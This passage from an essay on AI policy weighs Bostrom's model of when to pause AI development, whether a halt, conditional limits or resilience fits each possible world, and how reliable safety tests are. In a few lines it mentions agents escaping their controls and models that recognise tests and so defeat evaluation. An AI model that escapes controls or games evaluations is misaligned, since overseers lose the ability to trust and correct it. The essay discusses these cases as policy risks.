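The comparison with never building superintelligence also has limited use, because even Yudkowsky and Soares want a very long delay rather than a permanent one. Bostrom's estimate of the best delay is often a few months or years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, since they can then study that system and use it in their research. In many of his scenarios, it's best to reach that level of capability quickly and then pause before full deployment.

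His model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay in his model has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to save more lives than are lost during the delay. With the actual death rate, 0.6 points is enough. Using that rate would justify longer pauses than his model does, at least while they last years and not decades.

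Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today. He warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted on a forum, that other important factors would affect the best date, including the goal of minimising the risk to humanity's long-term survival. If future generations count for much, protecting them may justify a delay that shortens existing people's lives by a few years. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from early cures than most people.

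Even for people alive today, the argument is weaker if less dangerous AI could produce many of the same cures. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could make a much longer delay worthwhile.

### Which mistake would be worse?

Nobody knows whether AI will remain a normal technology or soon become superintelligent, so any policy may turn out to suit the wrong world.

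| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience alone | Mostly money well spent, because the defences also work against ordinary attacks and accidents | Defences may be far too weak, and openly published models can't be recalled |
| Limits that apply once agreed evidence appears | Monitoring costs money, and a false alarm could delay useful products | The limits may come too late, but governments have already prepared to impose them |
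| A halt now | People lose years of economic and medical benefits, and governments gain power over computing that they may misuse | People gain time for safety research, unless someone cheats or the halt ends before they can use it |

The worst outcome in the table is relying on resilience alone when superintelligence is imminent, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. People could lift an unnecessary halt, though that wouldn't help those who had died waiting for a cure. This difference justifies some sacrifice for caution, but not unlimited sacrifice, since a halt can also go wrong even if the danger is real.

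Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI into less open and more destructive programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent by default.

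In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can solve this problem, because a policy that suits one world can do harm in the other. This is true of publishing the weights of the most capable models, but many other measures don't require choosing between the two worlds.

### What is worth doing in either world?

Most resilience measures pass this test, as do protecting model weights, giving independent evaluators access and reporting serious incidents. A register of large chip clusters is more controversial, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the register wastes only some money and time on paperwork. The burden of each of these measures is small enough to make it worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is fairly low.

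Research that narrows the range of estimates can also be worth a great deal. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and the only options are to do nothing or to impose a halt that costs $85,000 per person and removes half of the risk. Since the average probability is about 5 percent, a halt looks worthwhile. But if the true figure is 0.1 percent, the halt wastes $80,000 per person. Learning the true figure beforehand has a 50 percent chance of avoiding that waste, so the information is worth $40,000 to each American, almost half a year's GDP per person. No research could settle the question so completely, but even a small part of that value would pay for a very large research programme.

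In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is the same kind of risk, because research could show whether the assumptions behind it are true. They recommend funding studies of how attackers actually use AI, and joint projects between researchers who disagree. Unlike an asteroid, AI changes while people study it, so some of the answers will quickly go out of date.

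### Limits that wait for evidence

A conditional limit is a rule, agreed on now, that restricts AI development only if a specified measurement passes a specified level. It can attract people who disagree about the danger. A doubter who sees a 5 percent chance of the measurement passing that level expects to bear only 5 percent of the restriction's burden, while someone who expects superintelligence gets a commitment to act when action is needed. It also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection of principle, because the limit would be justified by evidence that both sides had agreed in advance to accept.

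Governments would have to write the rule well before they need it. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, and many laws take longer than that to pass. The rule would need to specify who does the measuring, which work must stop and what would allow it to resume. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is a good reason to put the rule in law.

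Choosing the trigger is harder. If the trigger had been a doubling of one company's pace of progress, METR's report on Anthropic might already have set it off, and doubters could reasonably object that the report mostly concerned well-specified tasks. A better trigger would be an event closer to the danger, such as agents repeatedly escaping their controls or AI completing open-ended research without human direction. But one that is too close might leave no time to act.

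Developers could also use safety tests to decide whether to launch a particular system. Bostrom models a policy in which developers keep working on a system if it fails a test and become more willing to launch it if it passes. He assumes that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time. Such a system would pass three tests in a row about half the time, so a few passes are weak evidence of safety.

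Tests are still useful. Suppose evaluators think a new system is equally likely to carry a 5 percent or a 50 percent risk, an average of 27.5 percent. If the system passes three tests, the lower figure becomes much more likely to be right, and the average falls to about 11 percent, which is still far too high for most people to accept.

This calculation assumes that the model doesn't recognise the tests. Legislators would therefore have to decide what happens when evaluators can't reach a conclusion, as with GPT-6 Astra. If an inconclusive result meant delaying release, companies would have a strong reason to make their systems easier to test. The rule would also delay some harmless products, so it makes sense to apply it only to the few most capable models.
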